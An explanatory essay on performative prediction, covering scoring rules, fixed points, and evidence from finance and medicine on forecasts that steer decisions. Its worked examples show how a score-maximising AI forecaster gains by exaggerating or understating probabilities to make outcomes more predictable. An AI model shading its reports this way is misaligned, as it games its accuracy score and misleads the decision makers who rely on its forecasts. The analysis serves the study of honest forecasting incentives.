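# When an AI forecaster's predictions steer the decisions they forecast

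## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A company must decide how much to spend on launching a new product. Its managers ask an AI system for the probability that the launch will succeed, and the higher the probability, the more they spend on advertising and staff. The AI reports 60%. Because well-funded launches succeed more often than poorly funded ones, this forecast affects whether the launch succeeds.

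A performative forecast changes the probability of the outcome it predicts. The forecaster is the person, market or AI system that reports the probability, and the decision maker is whoever acts on it. Performative forecasts raise the questions of whether the reported probability can still be right and whether the forecaster still has a reason to report its actual estimate.

Many forecasts in lending and medicine already change the outcomes they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, describes a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, and the heavier payments can cause the default. In one of the review's hospital examples, a model predicts that a patient will probably be readmitted soon after discharge, so staff arrange follow-up care and the patient stays well. In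 another, a model gives a patient a high chance of dying, so doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. If the forecasts are scored against these outcomes, the readmission forecast counts as an error because it helped prevent the readmission, while the death forecast counts as accurate even though it helped cause the death.

A forecast can also change the record of an event without changing the event itself. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* gives the example of software that forecasts where crime will be high. Police send more patrols there, and the patrols record more crime, whether or not more crime took place. The same problem can affect the product launch if "success" is a matter of judgement, because managers who were told to expect a success may later count a middling launch as one.

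### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from a story the sociologist Merton told in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). Depositors at a solvent bank in 1932 hear a rumour that it is failing, and their withdrawals ruin it. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. His definition required the first belief to be false, but later writers dropped that condition. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) defines a self-fulfilling forecast as one that causes itself to be correct, and a self-defeating forecast as one that causes itself to be incorrect. Merton had mentioned the self-defeating kind in a footnote, under the name "suicidal prophecy".

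The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised the problem before Merton. In 1928 he argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would alter the economy it described. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the reply to two papers from 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about elections, where a published poll can draw voters to the leader or the underdog. Both papers showed that forecasters can account for the effect of a public forecast and still predict correctly.

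Each possible forecast results in some true chance of success. That chance can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%. So if it changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, it must equal the forecast at some point in that range. A forecast at which this happens is called a fixed point, and it is correct once its own effect on the outcome is counted.

Suppose the launch's true chance of success is 30% plus half of whatever the AI reports. A report of 20% leads to a true chance of 40%, and a report of 80% leads to 70%. A report of 60% leads to 60%, so 60% is the fixed point. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a general formula for forecasts like this, which pull the true chance towards the report. It gives a second formula for forecasts that move the true chance closer to 50% as the report gets closer to 0% or 100%. This can happen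 when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. If that candidate's chance would have been 80% with no forecast, a forecast of 90% lowers it to about 61%, but a forecast of about 73% is accurate because it lowers the chance to the same figure.

Knowing that a fixed point exists guarantees little, though, because there may be several, and they may describe very different futures. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of the bank run in which a newspaper's AI replaces the rumour. The probability of a run depends on the AI's forecast in such a way that 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. The AI would be telling the truth if it reported either 10% or 90%, so honesty alone doesn't determine which it reports, even though depositors would much prefer a 10% risk.

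There may also be no fixed point, because many decision rules, which map forecasts to actions, switch actions at a threshold (such as "approve at 60% or more"). Suppose the company sends an emergency team only to launches with a forecast below 60%, and that launches succeed 80% of the time with the team and 40% without it. Every forecast below 60% is then too low, and every forecast of 60% or more is too high. In a pandemic example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecast of many infections triggers the distancing rules that prevent them.

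It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a correct public forecast may not exist even in a well-behaved model economy, unless the forecast draws on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating forecasts of social events leave at least one correct forecast available. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, used a weaker standard, being right on average. He proved that a forecaster who may choose at random among several forecasts can always meet this standard, however abruptly the world responds, and can learn to do so from a reasonable amount of data. In the emergency-team example, switching at random between 59% and 60% would produce successes about 60% of the time.

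### Paying for an honest probability

So a correct or nearly correct forecast usually exists. Whether the forecaster will report it depends on the reward for doing so. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, worked on this problem in a 1956 paper. As McCarthy (1981) later described it in a letter, a client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed. The first problem is to find a payment rule that leads the weatherman to report the probabilities he believes.

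A payment or score with this property is a proper scoring rule: on average, an honest report earns the best score. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The most familiar example is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, subtract the outcome from the forecast, and square the difference. The result is a loss, so lower is better. Here is the expected loss for three reports when the true chance of success is 60%, whatever the forecaster reports:

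| Report | Loss if the launch succeeds (60% of the time) | Loss if it fails (40% of the time) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The middle row, for example, is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. For any true probability *q* and any report *p*, the expected loss works out as

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The term (*p* − *q*)² is the penalty for reporting a probability other than the true one, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. The term *q*(1 − *q*) measures how hard the event is to predict. It is largest when *q* is 1/2 and zero when *q* is 0 or 1. A weatherman cannot change this second term because his forecast does not affect the weather, so the best he can do is set *p* equal to *q*.

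Boeken and colleagues point out that one of the numbered assumptions in McCarthy's 1956 paper is that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. Most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption without listing it, but the assumption is false for the product launch.

### Shading and lost information

Once the report can move *q*, the forecaster can lower its expected loss by making the event easier to predict. In the earlier launch example, the true chance is 30% plus half the report. An honest AI reports 60% and expects a loss of 0.24. If it reports 70%, the true chance rises to 65% and the expected loss falls to 0.23, so the score improves even though the report is five points too high. This is shading for accuracy. Shading means reporting a probability other than the one the forecaster believes, because of what the report will cause or earn. Here, the report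 makes the world more predictable. The forecaster can have this incentive without caring about the product. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring report is almost never exactly honest.

A forecaster may also shade its report because it has a stake in the decision, meaning that it gains or loses something from the decision apart from its accuracy score. Suppose the company funds launches at 60% or more, and the forecaster is a product manager who believes the chance is 55% and wants the budget. Suppose also that the money does not change the odds. Reporting 60% instead of 55% then adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the manager's expected Brier loss. If the budget matters more to the manager than that loss, the manager will report 60%. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, describe such a report as "paid for twice", by the scoring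 rule and by the decision it triggers.

The remedy depends on why the forecaster shades the forecast. If a manager does it because of an interest in the budget, removing that interest or rewarding accuracy more would help. Neither would stop a disinterested AI from shading its forecast to score better on accuracy, and a larger reward for accuracy would give it more reason to do so.

Information can also be lost when every forecast is honest. Suppose two launches would have a 60% and a 20% chance of success if left alone. For each percentage point the forecast falls below 100%, the company pays for repairs that add one point to the chance of success. The honest forecasts, which account for these repairs, are 80% and 60%, and both are correct. But the forecasts are only 20 points apart, while the chances without repairs were 40 points apart. A reader who sees only "60%" can't tell that the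 second launch would probably fail without repairs. If the repairs were three times as effective, the forecasts would be only 10 points apart.

Perdomo constructs an extreme case in which the forecasts are perfectly calibrated (events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability) but explain none of the variation in outcomes. The forecaster may also stop looking for information. *Optimal Information Acquisition Under Intervention* describes a policy maker who offsets every shock and holds the outcome at 2%. A forecaster who knows this can report 2% every time without studying the economy, and will be right. Scoring rules that reward honesty cannot fix this, because the forecaster is already honest. The decision maker has to ask a different question or respond differently to the answer.

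### Share prices as forecasts

Finance has studied a version of this for decades. A share is a claim on a firm's future cash flows, so its price is a forecast of them, expressed in money instead of probability. The price pools the judgments of many traders who each know something different, and it can be a good forecast. Goldstein (2019), in *Learning from Market Prices*, cites the finding that orange-juice futures improve on conventional weather forecasts. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012), a review of the theory, lists managers, lenders, directors, regulators and customers among those who learn from a share price and then act in ways that change what the firm is worth. Economists call this the feedback effect, and it brings the same problems as the AI's launch forecast. A trader with the right holdings may profit by pushing the price to mislead the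 firm, which amounts to shading a forecast to serve a stake. And if a bank's share price already reflects an expected rescue by the regulator, the price may be accurate but give the regulator little information about whether the bank needs rescuing. For this reason, Bond and colleagues argue for judging prices by how useful they are for decisions, and not only by how well they forecast cash flows.

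The comparison is weakest on motive. A trader's position, such as a stock of shares or a bet that they will fall, gains or loses money whenever the price moves, so an economist who knows the position can work out which prices the trader would like to see. An AI forecaster usually has no such position, and any motives it has come from its training. Even the claim that it "believes" one probability and reports another is an assumption, which Oesterheld and colleagues make explicitly.

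Some developers do train forecasting models on proper scores, which brings the AI closer to McCarthy's weatherman. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses these scores both to evaluate and to train its forecasting agents. But knowing which score a model was trained on is not enough to know what drives its forecasts. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five strictly proper scores as the reward for language models answering questions about politics, business, sport and other subjects. All five favour honest reports in theory, but the forecasters trained on them behaved differently from one another.

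Rubi and Johannes, writing on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, consider a forecaster trained on historical data. Those data contain no case in which the model's own forecast affected the result. The model could therefore learn to predict either what will happen after people read its forecast or what would have happened without it, and training on past questions would reward both equally.

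## Measuring how far decisions follow a forecast

Before relying on a forecaster, a decision maker needs to know how much the forecast can move the outcome. The influence slope is the number of percentage points the true probability moves when the forecast moves by one point. In the launch example, where the true chance of success is 30% plus half the forecast, the slope is 0.5. When the slope is zero, the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, as with McCarthy's weatherman. With any other slope, an accuracy score can reward shading the forecast.

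### Following the forecast from reader to outcome

The estimate starts with a list of everyone who will see the forecast, including people who hear of it second-hand. For each of them, the decision maker works out what they would do differently if the forecast were ten points higher, and how much that would change the chance of the outcome. Suppose the company's launch forecast has four readers:

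| Reader | Response to a forecast ten points higher | Change in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Spend $200,000 more on advertising | +3 points |
| Bank | Lends more cheaply, so the company hires more staff | +1 point |
| Retailers | Stock the product in more shops | +2 points |
| Rival firm | Cuts the price of its own product | −1 point |

The changes add up to five points for a ten-point rise in the forecast, a slope of 0.5. Adding them assumes the responses don't depend on one another, but the extra advertising, for instance, may achieve less if few shops stock the product.

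Repeating the exercise at several forecasts is also useful, because the slope may vary. In the earlier example, the company sends the emergency team only to launches with a forecast below 60%. Moving the forecast from 40% to 50% therefore changes nothing, but moving it from 59% to 60% cuts the chance of success from 80% to 40%.

A forecast can change millions of decisions and still have an influence slope of zero, if those decisions don't affect the outcome being forecast. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent weekly forecasts of the local start of the monsoon to 38 million farmers. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that produced them, which combines two AI weather models with a statistical model of past seasons. A farmer who reads the forecast can plant earlier or later, or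 buy drought-tolerant seed, but these choices don't affect when the rain arrives. If the ministry used the same system to forecast the harvest, the slope might not be zero, because planting dates affect harvests.

How much readers respond also depends on what they already expected. Around latitude 18° north, the historical record alone gives a 9% chance that the monsoon will start in the week after 26 June. If it has not started by that date, the same record gives a 42% chance, so a farmer who is still waiting for it would learn nothing new from a forecast of 42%.

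Aitken and colleagues therefore scored their system against both baselines. In 2025 its Brier score was about 20% better than the fixed historical record's. Against the updated record, which is harder to beat, its score for forecasts one week ahead was about 15% better across 2000 to 2024, and the gain shrank at longer ranges. At those ranges the AI weather models alone did not reliably beat the updated record, so the team combined the two.

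### Why past records mislead

A slope estimated from a few years of a company's forecasts and budgets can be misleading, because the AI and the managers often respond to the same facts. When market research is encouraging, the AI raises its forecast and the managers raise the budget. The managers might have raised it just as much without the AI.

The same doubt applies to a large study of company announcements by Cao, Goldstein, He and Zhao. As Morck (2024) summarises it in discussion slides, the study covers 48,181 disclosures about AI that American listed firms made between 2010 and 2019. Firms whose share price rose around the disclosure went on to invest more in AI, and firms whose price fell invested less. The managers may have followed the share price, or managers and investors may both have known which plans were good.

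Comparing forecasts with outcomes doesn't measure the forecaster's influence either. If a forecaster is calibrated, the success rate rises by one percentage point for each percentage point increase in the forecast, however much influence the forecaster has. A calibrated weatherman's record shows this pattern even though his influence slope is zero, because his forecasts don't change the weather.

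Records can obscure a real effect as well as suggest a false one. A low share price may attract a takeover bid because the buyer can get the firm cheaply. But investors who expect a bid buy the shares, which raises the price before the bid arrives. Many firms that are about to receive bids therefore don't look cheap, and a researcher who compares prices with bids may conclude that prices hardly affect bids.

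To isolate the forecast's effect on the outcome, the decision maker needs a change in the forecast that is unrelated to the outcome's other causes. A company could toss a coin before each launch and, if it lands heads, add five percentage points to the AI's forecast before showing it to the managers. The two groups of launches would be alike on average in every other way. If the launches with inflated forecasts succeeded 2.5 percentage points more often, the slope would be 0.5, meaning that each point added to the forecast raised the success rate by half a point.

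With success rates near 60%, the company would need about 6,000 launches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. It could learn much sooner whether the inflated number led to bigger budgets, and separately estimate how a bigger budget affects a launch's success. Aitken and colleagues similarly recommend testing whether a forecast changes farmers' planting decisions, which researchers can measure more precisely than harvests or profits.

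Some decision makers can't use false numbers. A hospital, for example, shouldn't inflate a patient's predicted risk of death to see how doctors respond. It might still introduce a new model on some wards before others, in random order. That would measure the total effect of having the forecasts, but not the effect of each additional percentage point of predicted risk.

### Managers who read share prices

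Economists can't assign share prices at random, so they have spent decades looking for substitutes for random assignment. Their results are the best available guide to how strongly experienced decision makers follow a forecast.

Mergers are useful for studying whether decisions follow a forecast, because investors react to a deal before the managers have to complete it. In November 2000, news broke that Coca-Cola was in talks to buy Quaker Oats. Coca-Cola's shares fell 8% that day and 2% the next, its board rejected the deal, and the shares then rebounded by 8%. The board may have been responding to the fall in the share price, or it may have had doubts of its own.

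Luo (2005), in *Do Insiders Learn from Outsiders?*, studied a large sample of such announcements and found that the market's reaction predicts whether the companies go through with the deal. Luo tested whether this was because investors guess which deals will collapse or because they see the same flaws as the managers, and found that neither explanation accounts for the result. The link was also stronger where the companies had more to gain from listening to the market, such as when they could cancel the deal more easily. An earlier study by Jennings and Mazzeo (1991) found no sign that managers listen, but Bond and colleagues point out that Luo had a much larger sample and tests closer to the theory.

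Chen, Goldstein and Jiang (2007), in *Price Informativeness and Investment Sensitivity to Stock Price*, asked the same question about investment in general. They reasoned that a manager who learns from the share price should follow it more closely when it contains information the manager lacks. Their data consisted of 68,277 annual observations of 7,268 American firms from 1981 to 2001.

The study used two measures to tell which stock prices contain private information, meaning information that traders have dug up for themselves. The first was the share of a stock's daily movements that the market and the firm's industry fail to explain. The second was an estimate of how much of the trading comes from informed traders, based on days when buy and sell orders are badly out of balance.

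By both measures, managers followed prices more closely when the prices were more informative. When a firm's market value rose by an amount equal to the book value of its assets, its yearly investment was higher by about 3.1% of its assets if its price ranked at the 25th percentile for unexplained movement, and by about 3.7% if it ranked at the 75th, an increase of 19%. The measure based on informed trading gave an increase of 21%.

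Managers follow some prices more closely than others, which makes it harder to argue that prices and managers merely respond to the same public news. Chen and colleagues also found that investment followed the price less closely at firms whose insiders traded more, which suggests that managers with more information of their own rely less on the market. Investment also followed the price less closely at firms with more analysts, who in those years got much of their information from the managers. Still, Chen and colleagues concede that their measures might pick out firms that depend on the stock market for some other reason.

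### Learning or cheaper capital

One such reason is that a firm with a high share price can sell new shares on good terms and spend the proceeds on a factory. Its investment will then follow its share price even if its managers think the price is wrong. Baker, Stein and Wurgler (2003) found that investment follows the price more closely at firms that are short of capital, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

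Chen and colleagues sorted their firms into five groups by how short of capital they were, and concluded that both explanations, learning from prices and shortage of capital, are partly right. Later work supported the learning explanation. Bond and colleagues report that when Bakke and Whited (2010) corrected for errors in measuring the price variable, they still found an effect of informative prices but no longer found one of capital shortages.

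Researchers can also ask managers how they use share prices. For *Market Feedback*, Goldstein, Liu and Yang (2023) surveyed every firm listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen through China's securities regulator, which sent out their questions. In 2022, 98% of the 4,732 firms replied. Among those that watched their own share price, 80.4% said they did so to learn something useful for investment decisions, and 68.7% said the price affected their ability to raise money. Firms could choose more than one reason, and many evidently chose both. Of those that wanted to learn, 90.2% hoped to find out about the economy or their industry, which fits the idea that traders know things managers don't.

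The firms' behaviour matched their answers to the regulator's questionnaire, which gives some reason to trust those answers. Chinese firms can suspend trading in their own shares. Firms that said they learned from the share price were less likely to suspend trading, while firms that cared about raising money were more likely to suspend it after a large fall. The link between informative prices and investment also came mainly from firms that said they learned from prices. These findings don't measure how far a given price change moves a decision.

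The distinction matters for an AI forecast too. If the bank in the launch example lends more cheaply when the forecast is high, the forecast affects the launch even if the managers ignore it. Teaching the managers to be sceptical would then remove only part of the slope.

### Price falls that have nothing to do with the firm

The closest thing to random assignment in this literature is a sale of shares by someone who needs cash. When investors pull their money out of a mutual fund, the fund has to sell some of its holdings, which may push down the share price of a healthy firm. If other people then treat the firm differently, the price must be the cause.

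Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2012), in *The Impact of Prices on Takeovers*, applied this idea to 6,555 takeover bids for American firms between 1980 and 2007. For each firm they estimated a discount, the gap between its market value and the value of successful firms of the same kind. A simple comparison suggested that discounts hardly matter. Firms at the 75th percentile of the discount were about one percentage point more likely to receive a bid in the following year than firms at the 25th. In a typical year, about 6% of firms receive a bid.

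They then looked only at the part of the discount that came from fund withdrawals. For each fund that had lost at least 5% of its assets, they calculated what it would have sold if it had cut all its holdings in proportion. This excluded sales that a fund manager had chosen to make because of bad news. They also left out funds that specialise in one industry, since investors might withdraw from those because of the industry's troubles. With these steps, the effect rose from one percentage point to seven.

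The gap between the two figures comes largely from investors anticipating bids. Edmans and colleagues estimate that each additional percentage point in the chance of a takeover shrinks the discount by about 1.2 percentage points. Their design accounts for this anticipation and for facts that affect both prices and bids, but it doesn't establish that the bidders learned anything from the price. A bid may instead have become more attractive because the target's shareholders, seeing a lower price, were willing to accept less.

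Dessaint, Foucault and colleagues (2019), in *Noisy Stock Prices and Corporate Investment*, found a way to separate the effect of managers learning from share prices from the effect of those prices on financing. They studied how American firms reacted between 1996 and 2011 when fund withdrawals pushed down the share prices of other firms selling similar products. A competitor's share price doesn't determine what a firm can get for its own shares, but a manager may take a fall in that price as a sign that demand is weakening.

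After a typical fall of this kind (one standard deviation), the average firm cut its investment by 4.3%, even with its own share price held constant. There was no significant link between the competitors' falls and greater difficulty in borrowing or raising capital. When share prices fell among the competitors of one division of a company, the company moved investment from that division to its others. All the divisions share a chief executive and a source of finance, so a company-wide shortage of capital can't explain the shift.

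On this account, the managers were responding to noise. That could still be sensible, because a manager who can't tell a meaningful fall from a meaningless one may do better on average by responding to both. But it means a forecast can move decisions even when it is wrong, and a forecaster that shaded its forecasts would be exploiting this.

Wardlaw (2020), in *Measuring Mutual Fund Flow Pressure as Shock to Stock Returns*, showed that the standard withdrawal measure is seriously flawed because it includes the stock's own return during the quarter of the withdrawals. A firm whose shares fell because of bad news can therefore look like one that suffered from forced selling. Dessaint and colleagues had observed a price fall of about 10%, followed by a recovery over roughly two years, and took the recovery as evidence that the fall was noise. Once Wardlaw removed the return from the measure,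 withdrawals produced only a negligible fall and no recovery, and many published results no longer held.

Berger (2019) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. She reproduced the finding that price falls from withdrawals affect a firm's investment, share issues and payouts, but attributed it to selection bias because the firms exposed to the withdrawals were not comparable with the rest.

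The seven-point effect on takeovers and the 4.3% cut in investment both depend on the withdrawal measure, so neither figure is safe to reuse. The studies of mergers and of informative prices, and the Chinese survey, don't use that measure. Together they are good evidence that managers follow prices, but they leave the strength of the effect uncertain. Anyone who needs an influence slope for a particular AI forecaster will have to estimate it where people use the forecasts.

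### People who know that an AI has predicted them

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran four online studies with 1,305 people, based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A holds $1. Box B holds either $3 or nothing. A participant may take both boxes or only Box B. An AI has supposedly predicted the choice beforehand, and Box B holds the $3 only if the AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B.

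The participants didn't know the prediction, and they knew that nothing they did could change the contents of Box B. Taking both boxes therefore always paid $1 more. Someone who believes that the AI can foresee their choice may still give up the dollar, hoping that the AI predicted they would.

In the first study, 41% of people gave up the dollar when an AI had supposedly filled the box, compared with 26% when a random wheel had. In the second, larger study, 42% to 45% gave it up with the AI and 15.3% with a random device. Across the two studies, the AI raised the odds of giving up the dollar by a factor of 3.39. Participants were randomly assigned to the AI or the random device, so differences between the people can't easily explain this effect. No algorithm actually predicted anything, and participants had no information about the supposed AI's accuracy.

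These experiments don't yield an influence slope, because the participants never saw a forecast that could be higher or lower. But they add another group to the list of readers, people who may change their behaviour because they know a forecaster exists, before it has told them anything.

This effect doesn't seem to be specific to AI. In a third study, about imagined situations such as a job interview, people made the equivalent choice 26.7% of the time when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when there was no prediction. Experience with human forecasters may therefore be a reasonable starting point for guessing how people will respond to an AI.

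In the last study, people played five rounds and saw the result of each. The AI always predicted that half of them would take both boxes and that the other half would take only Box B. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because players in the first group increasingly took both boxes.

Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is that these players kept finding Box B empty and learned to take the dollar. Either way, someone looking only at the accuracy record would think the AI was getting better at forecasting. When a forecaster's accuracy improves after people start using it, the improvement may come from its influence on them.

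### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

In medicine this mistake can kill patients. Suppose a hospital has two groups of 100 patients. With the usual treatment, 60 patients would die in the first group and 20 in the second. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly gives the first group a 60% risk of death and the second a 20% risk. Doctors then decide that treatment is futile for anyone with a risk above 50%, so they stop treating the first group, and 90 of those patients die instead of 60.

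A common test of a medical model takes one patient who died and one who survived, and checks whether the model gave the higher risk to the one who died. Before the doctors began using this model, it would have passed 71% of the time, counting ties as half. After they began using it, the model caused 30 deaths and its pass rate rose to 85%.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2025) shows that models of this kind can keep ranking patients well even as their use makes patients worse off. Checking calibration gives more warning. In the example, the model forecasts 60% for a group in which 90% now die, so the hospital would notice that something had changed. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also point out that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, patients with a given forecast are dying as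 often as before, so the model has not improved their survival.

A hospital that noticed the error might retrain the model on its newest records. The model would then give the first group a 90% risk of death, which is correct as long as the doctors withhold treatment, and the higher number would make treatment look even more futile. To discover the harm, the hospital would have to compare the group's death rate with the rate when such patients still received treatment.

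## Working out which reports an accuracy score rewards

Suppose the company has measured an influence slope of 0.3 for its next launch. If the AI reports a probability *p*, the true chance of success is 0.42 + 0.3*p*. A report of 60% makes the true chance 60%, so 60% is the fixed point and the only honest forecast. The AI has no stake in the launch. It accounts for its forecast's effect on the result and picks the report with the lowest expected Brier loss.

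That report is 67.5%. The launch then succeeds 62.25% of the time, so the forecast is 5.25 points too high, but the expected loss falls from 0.24 to 0.23775. The table splits the loss into the two terms from the earlier formula, where *q* is the true chance:

| Report | True chance | Uncertainty, *q*(1 − *q*) | Error, (*p* − *q*)² | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 0.2451 | 0.0049 | 0.2500 |
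| 60% | 60% | 0.2400 | 0 | 0.2400 |
| 65% | 61.5% | 0.2368 | 0.0012 | 0.2380 |
| 67.5% | 62.25% | 0.2350 | 0.0028 | 0.2378 |
| 75% | 64.5% | 0.2290 | 0.0110 | 0.2400 |

Substituting 0.42 + 0.3*p* for *q* gives an expected loss of 0.42 − 0.54*p* + 0.4*p*², which is lowest when *p* is 0.54/0.8, or 0.675. Every report between 60% and 75% has a lower expected loss than the honest one.

### Why a small exaggeration pays

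If the forecaster raises its report from the honest 60% to 61%, the true chance rises by 0.3 points, which leaves the report 0.7 points too high. The squared error adds only 0.00005 to the loss. The launch also becomes slightly more predictable, which lowers the uncertainty term by 0.0006, about twelve times as much. Each further point adds more to the error penalty than the last, because the penalty grows with the square of the error. At 67.5%, another small increase would add as much to the penalty as it takes off the uncertainty term.

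The losses for a single launch show the same incentive. An AI that has reported 60% loses 0.16 if the launch succeeds and 0.36 if it fails, so it is better off if the launch succeeds, and a higher forecast makes success more likely. Had it reported 50%, it would lose 0.25 either way. Below 50%, it is better off if the launch fails, so it has an incentive to lower its forecast. For example, with the same slope and a fixed point of 40%, the best report is 32.5%.

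Switching to another strictly proper score doesn't remove the problem. A score that gave honest forecasters the same expected reward at every probability could not be strictly proper, so every strictly proper score rewards honest forecasts of some probabilities more than others. A forecaster that can change the true probability therefore has a reason to move it towards those with the highest expected reward. Under the Brier score and the other common scores, these are near 0% and 100%.

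### How the best report changes with the slope

Now keep the fixed point at 60% and change how strongly the launch responds to the forecast:

| Influence slope | Best report | True chance after that report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.3% | 60.1% |
| 0.2 | 63.3% | 60.7% |
| 0.3 | 67.5% | 62.3% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% |
| 0.44 | 96.7% | 76.1% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 92% |

The best report reaches 100% at a slope of 4/9, or about 0.44. The slope in the original launch example was 0.5, so a score-maximising AI would have called that launch certain to succeed when its true chance was 80%. At higher slopes the report stays at 100% and the true chance starts to move closer to it.

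For slopes below 0.5, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* gives a formula for the best report. If *h* is the honest forecast and *s* is the slope, the best report is

*h* + *s*(2*h* − 1)/(2 − 4*s*),

with anything below 0% or above 100% cut off at those limits. The cut-off destroys information. At a slope of 0.3, every launch with an honest forecast of 79% or more gets a report of 100%, and every launch at 21% or less gets 0%. At a slope of 0.5, the AI reports 100% for every launch whose honest forecast is above 50% and 0% for every launch below it. The company asked for a probability and gets a yes or a no.

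These examples all assume that the outcome moves towards the forecast. In the earlier election example, it moved away, because a confident forecast kept the leading candidate's supporters at home. The honest forecast there is about 73%, but the best-scoring report is about 68%, which raises the candidate's true chance to 76%. Understating the chance improves the score because it makes the election more predictable.

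The same paper also considers an auditor who may catch a false report and fine the forecaster. The expected fine grows with the report's distance from the truth. In the launch example, an expected fine equal to the squared distance from 60% would lower the best report from 67.5% to 62.1%. A larger fine would bring it closer to 60%, but no finite fine would bring it all the way, because the fine, like the Brier penalty, is negligible for very small lies. The auditor would also need a way to find out what the honest forecast was.

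### Results for other scores and other responses

Oesterheld and colleagues studied the problem without assuming a particular score or a straight-line response. In their model, a forecaster that reports *p* believes the event will then happen with probability *f*(*p*). The forecaster knows the function *f*, but the person who sets the score does not. The forecaster chooses the *p* that gives the highest expected score when the event has probability *f*(*p*), and it is honest if *f*(*p*) = *p*.

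Their first result is that no strictly proper score is safe for every *f*. For any such score and any fixed point other than 0% or 100%, there is some *f* that has only that fixed point and a slope below 1 everywhere, yet a dishonest report scores better than the honest one.

The proof begins with a world where the true chance always equals the forecast, so every report is honest and some of the more extreme ones score better than the chosen fixed point. It then changes the slope of *f* slightly, so that only the chosen fixed point remains. A small enough change barely affects the scores, so the extreme report still scores better. With a fixed point of 60% and a slope of 0.97, for example, a report of 100% makes the true chance 98.8%. Its expected Brier loss is 0.012, compared with 0.24 for the honest report of 60%.

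The second result is that, under certain conditions, such cases are the rule. Suppose someone draws *f* at random from a broad family of smooth curves. With probability one, no report strictly between 0% and 100% is both honest and the best available. An honest report in that range can be the best only by coincidence, if the influence slope is exactly zero at that point or if the fixed point falls exactly where both outcomes give the forecaster the same score (50% for the Brier score).

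The theorem requires the score to be twice differentiable and the slope of *f* to change without jumps or kinks. The random draw must also not favour any exact combination of height and slope. That last condition rules out the weatherman, whose slope is exactly zero, and the smoothness condition rules out decision rules with thresholds. So the theorem shows that once a forecast has some smooth influence, a forecaster would be exactly honest only by luck, though the lie could be as little as a hundredth of a point. It doesn't show that most real forecasters shade.

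### How large the error can be

Oesterheld and colleagues also put a limit on the size of the error. For a yes-or-no question, the best-scoring report satisfies

|*p* − *f*(*p*)| ≤ |*f*′(*p*)| × |*g*(*p*)| / *g*′(*p*).

The left side is the gap between the report and the true probability. On the right, *f*′(*p*) is the influence slope. The term *g*(*p*) is how much better a forecaster who reported *p* scores if the event happens than if it doesn't, so it measures the incentive to influence the outcome. The term *g*′(*p*) measures how sharply the score penalizes small departures from the truth.

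For the Brier score, *g*(*p*) is 2*p* − 1 and *g*′(*p*) is 2, so the gap is at most the slope times the report's distance from 50%. In the launch example, this limit is 0.3 × 17.5 points, or 5.25 points, which equals the gap in the first table. No report is more than 50 points from 50%, so the gap is at most half the slope. If a company measures a slope of 0.1, this kind of shading will put the forecast off by at most five points.

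The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Its limit is less than half as large, about 2.2 points for a slope of 0.1. The two scores differ little in the launch example, where the best report under the logarithmic score is 66.6%, but they differ greatly at a slope of 0.5. There the best report under the logarithmic score is 82%, with a true chance of 71%, while the Brier score leads to a report of 100%. The logarithmic score imposes an unlimited penalty on a forecaster that calls something certain and is wrong.

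The gap between the report and the truth understates how far the report is from the honest forecast, because the truth has moved as well. Oesterheld and colleagues bound that distance by dividing the gap by one minus the slope. In the launch example, 5.25 points divided by 0.7 gives 7.5 points, the distance from 60% to 67.5%.

This second limit becomes useless as the slope approaches 1. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which the only fixed point is 80%. Below 80%, the true chance is 2.4% plus 0.97 times the report, and above 80% it stays at 80%. A report of 0% gets the best expected Brier score and leaves the event a 2.4% chance of happening, compared with 80% under the only honest forecast. An evaluator who compared forecasts with outcomes would still find the forecaster almost perfectly accurate.

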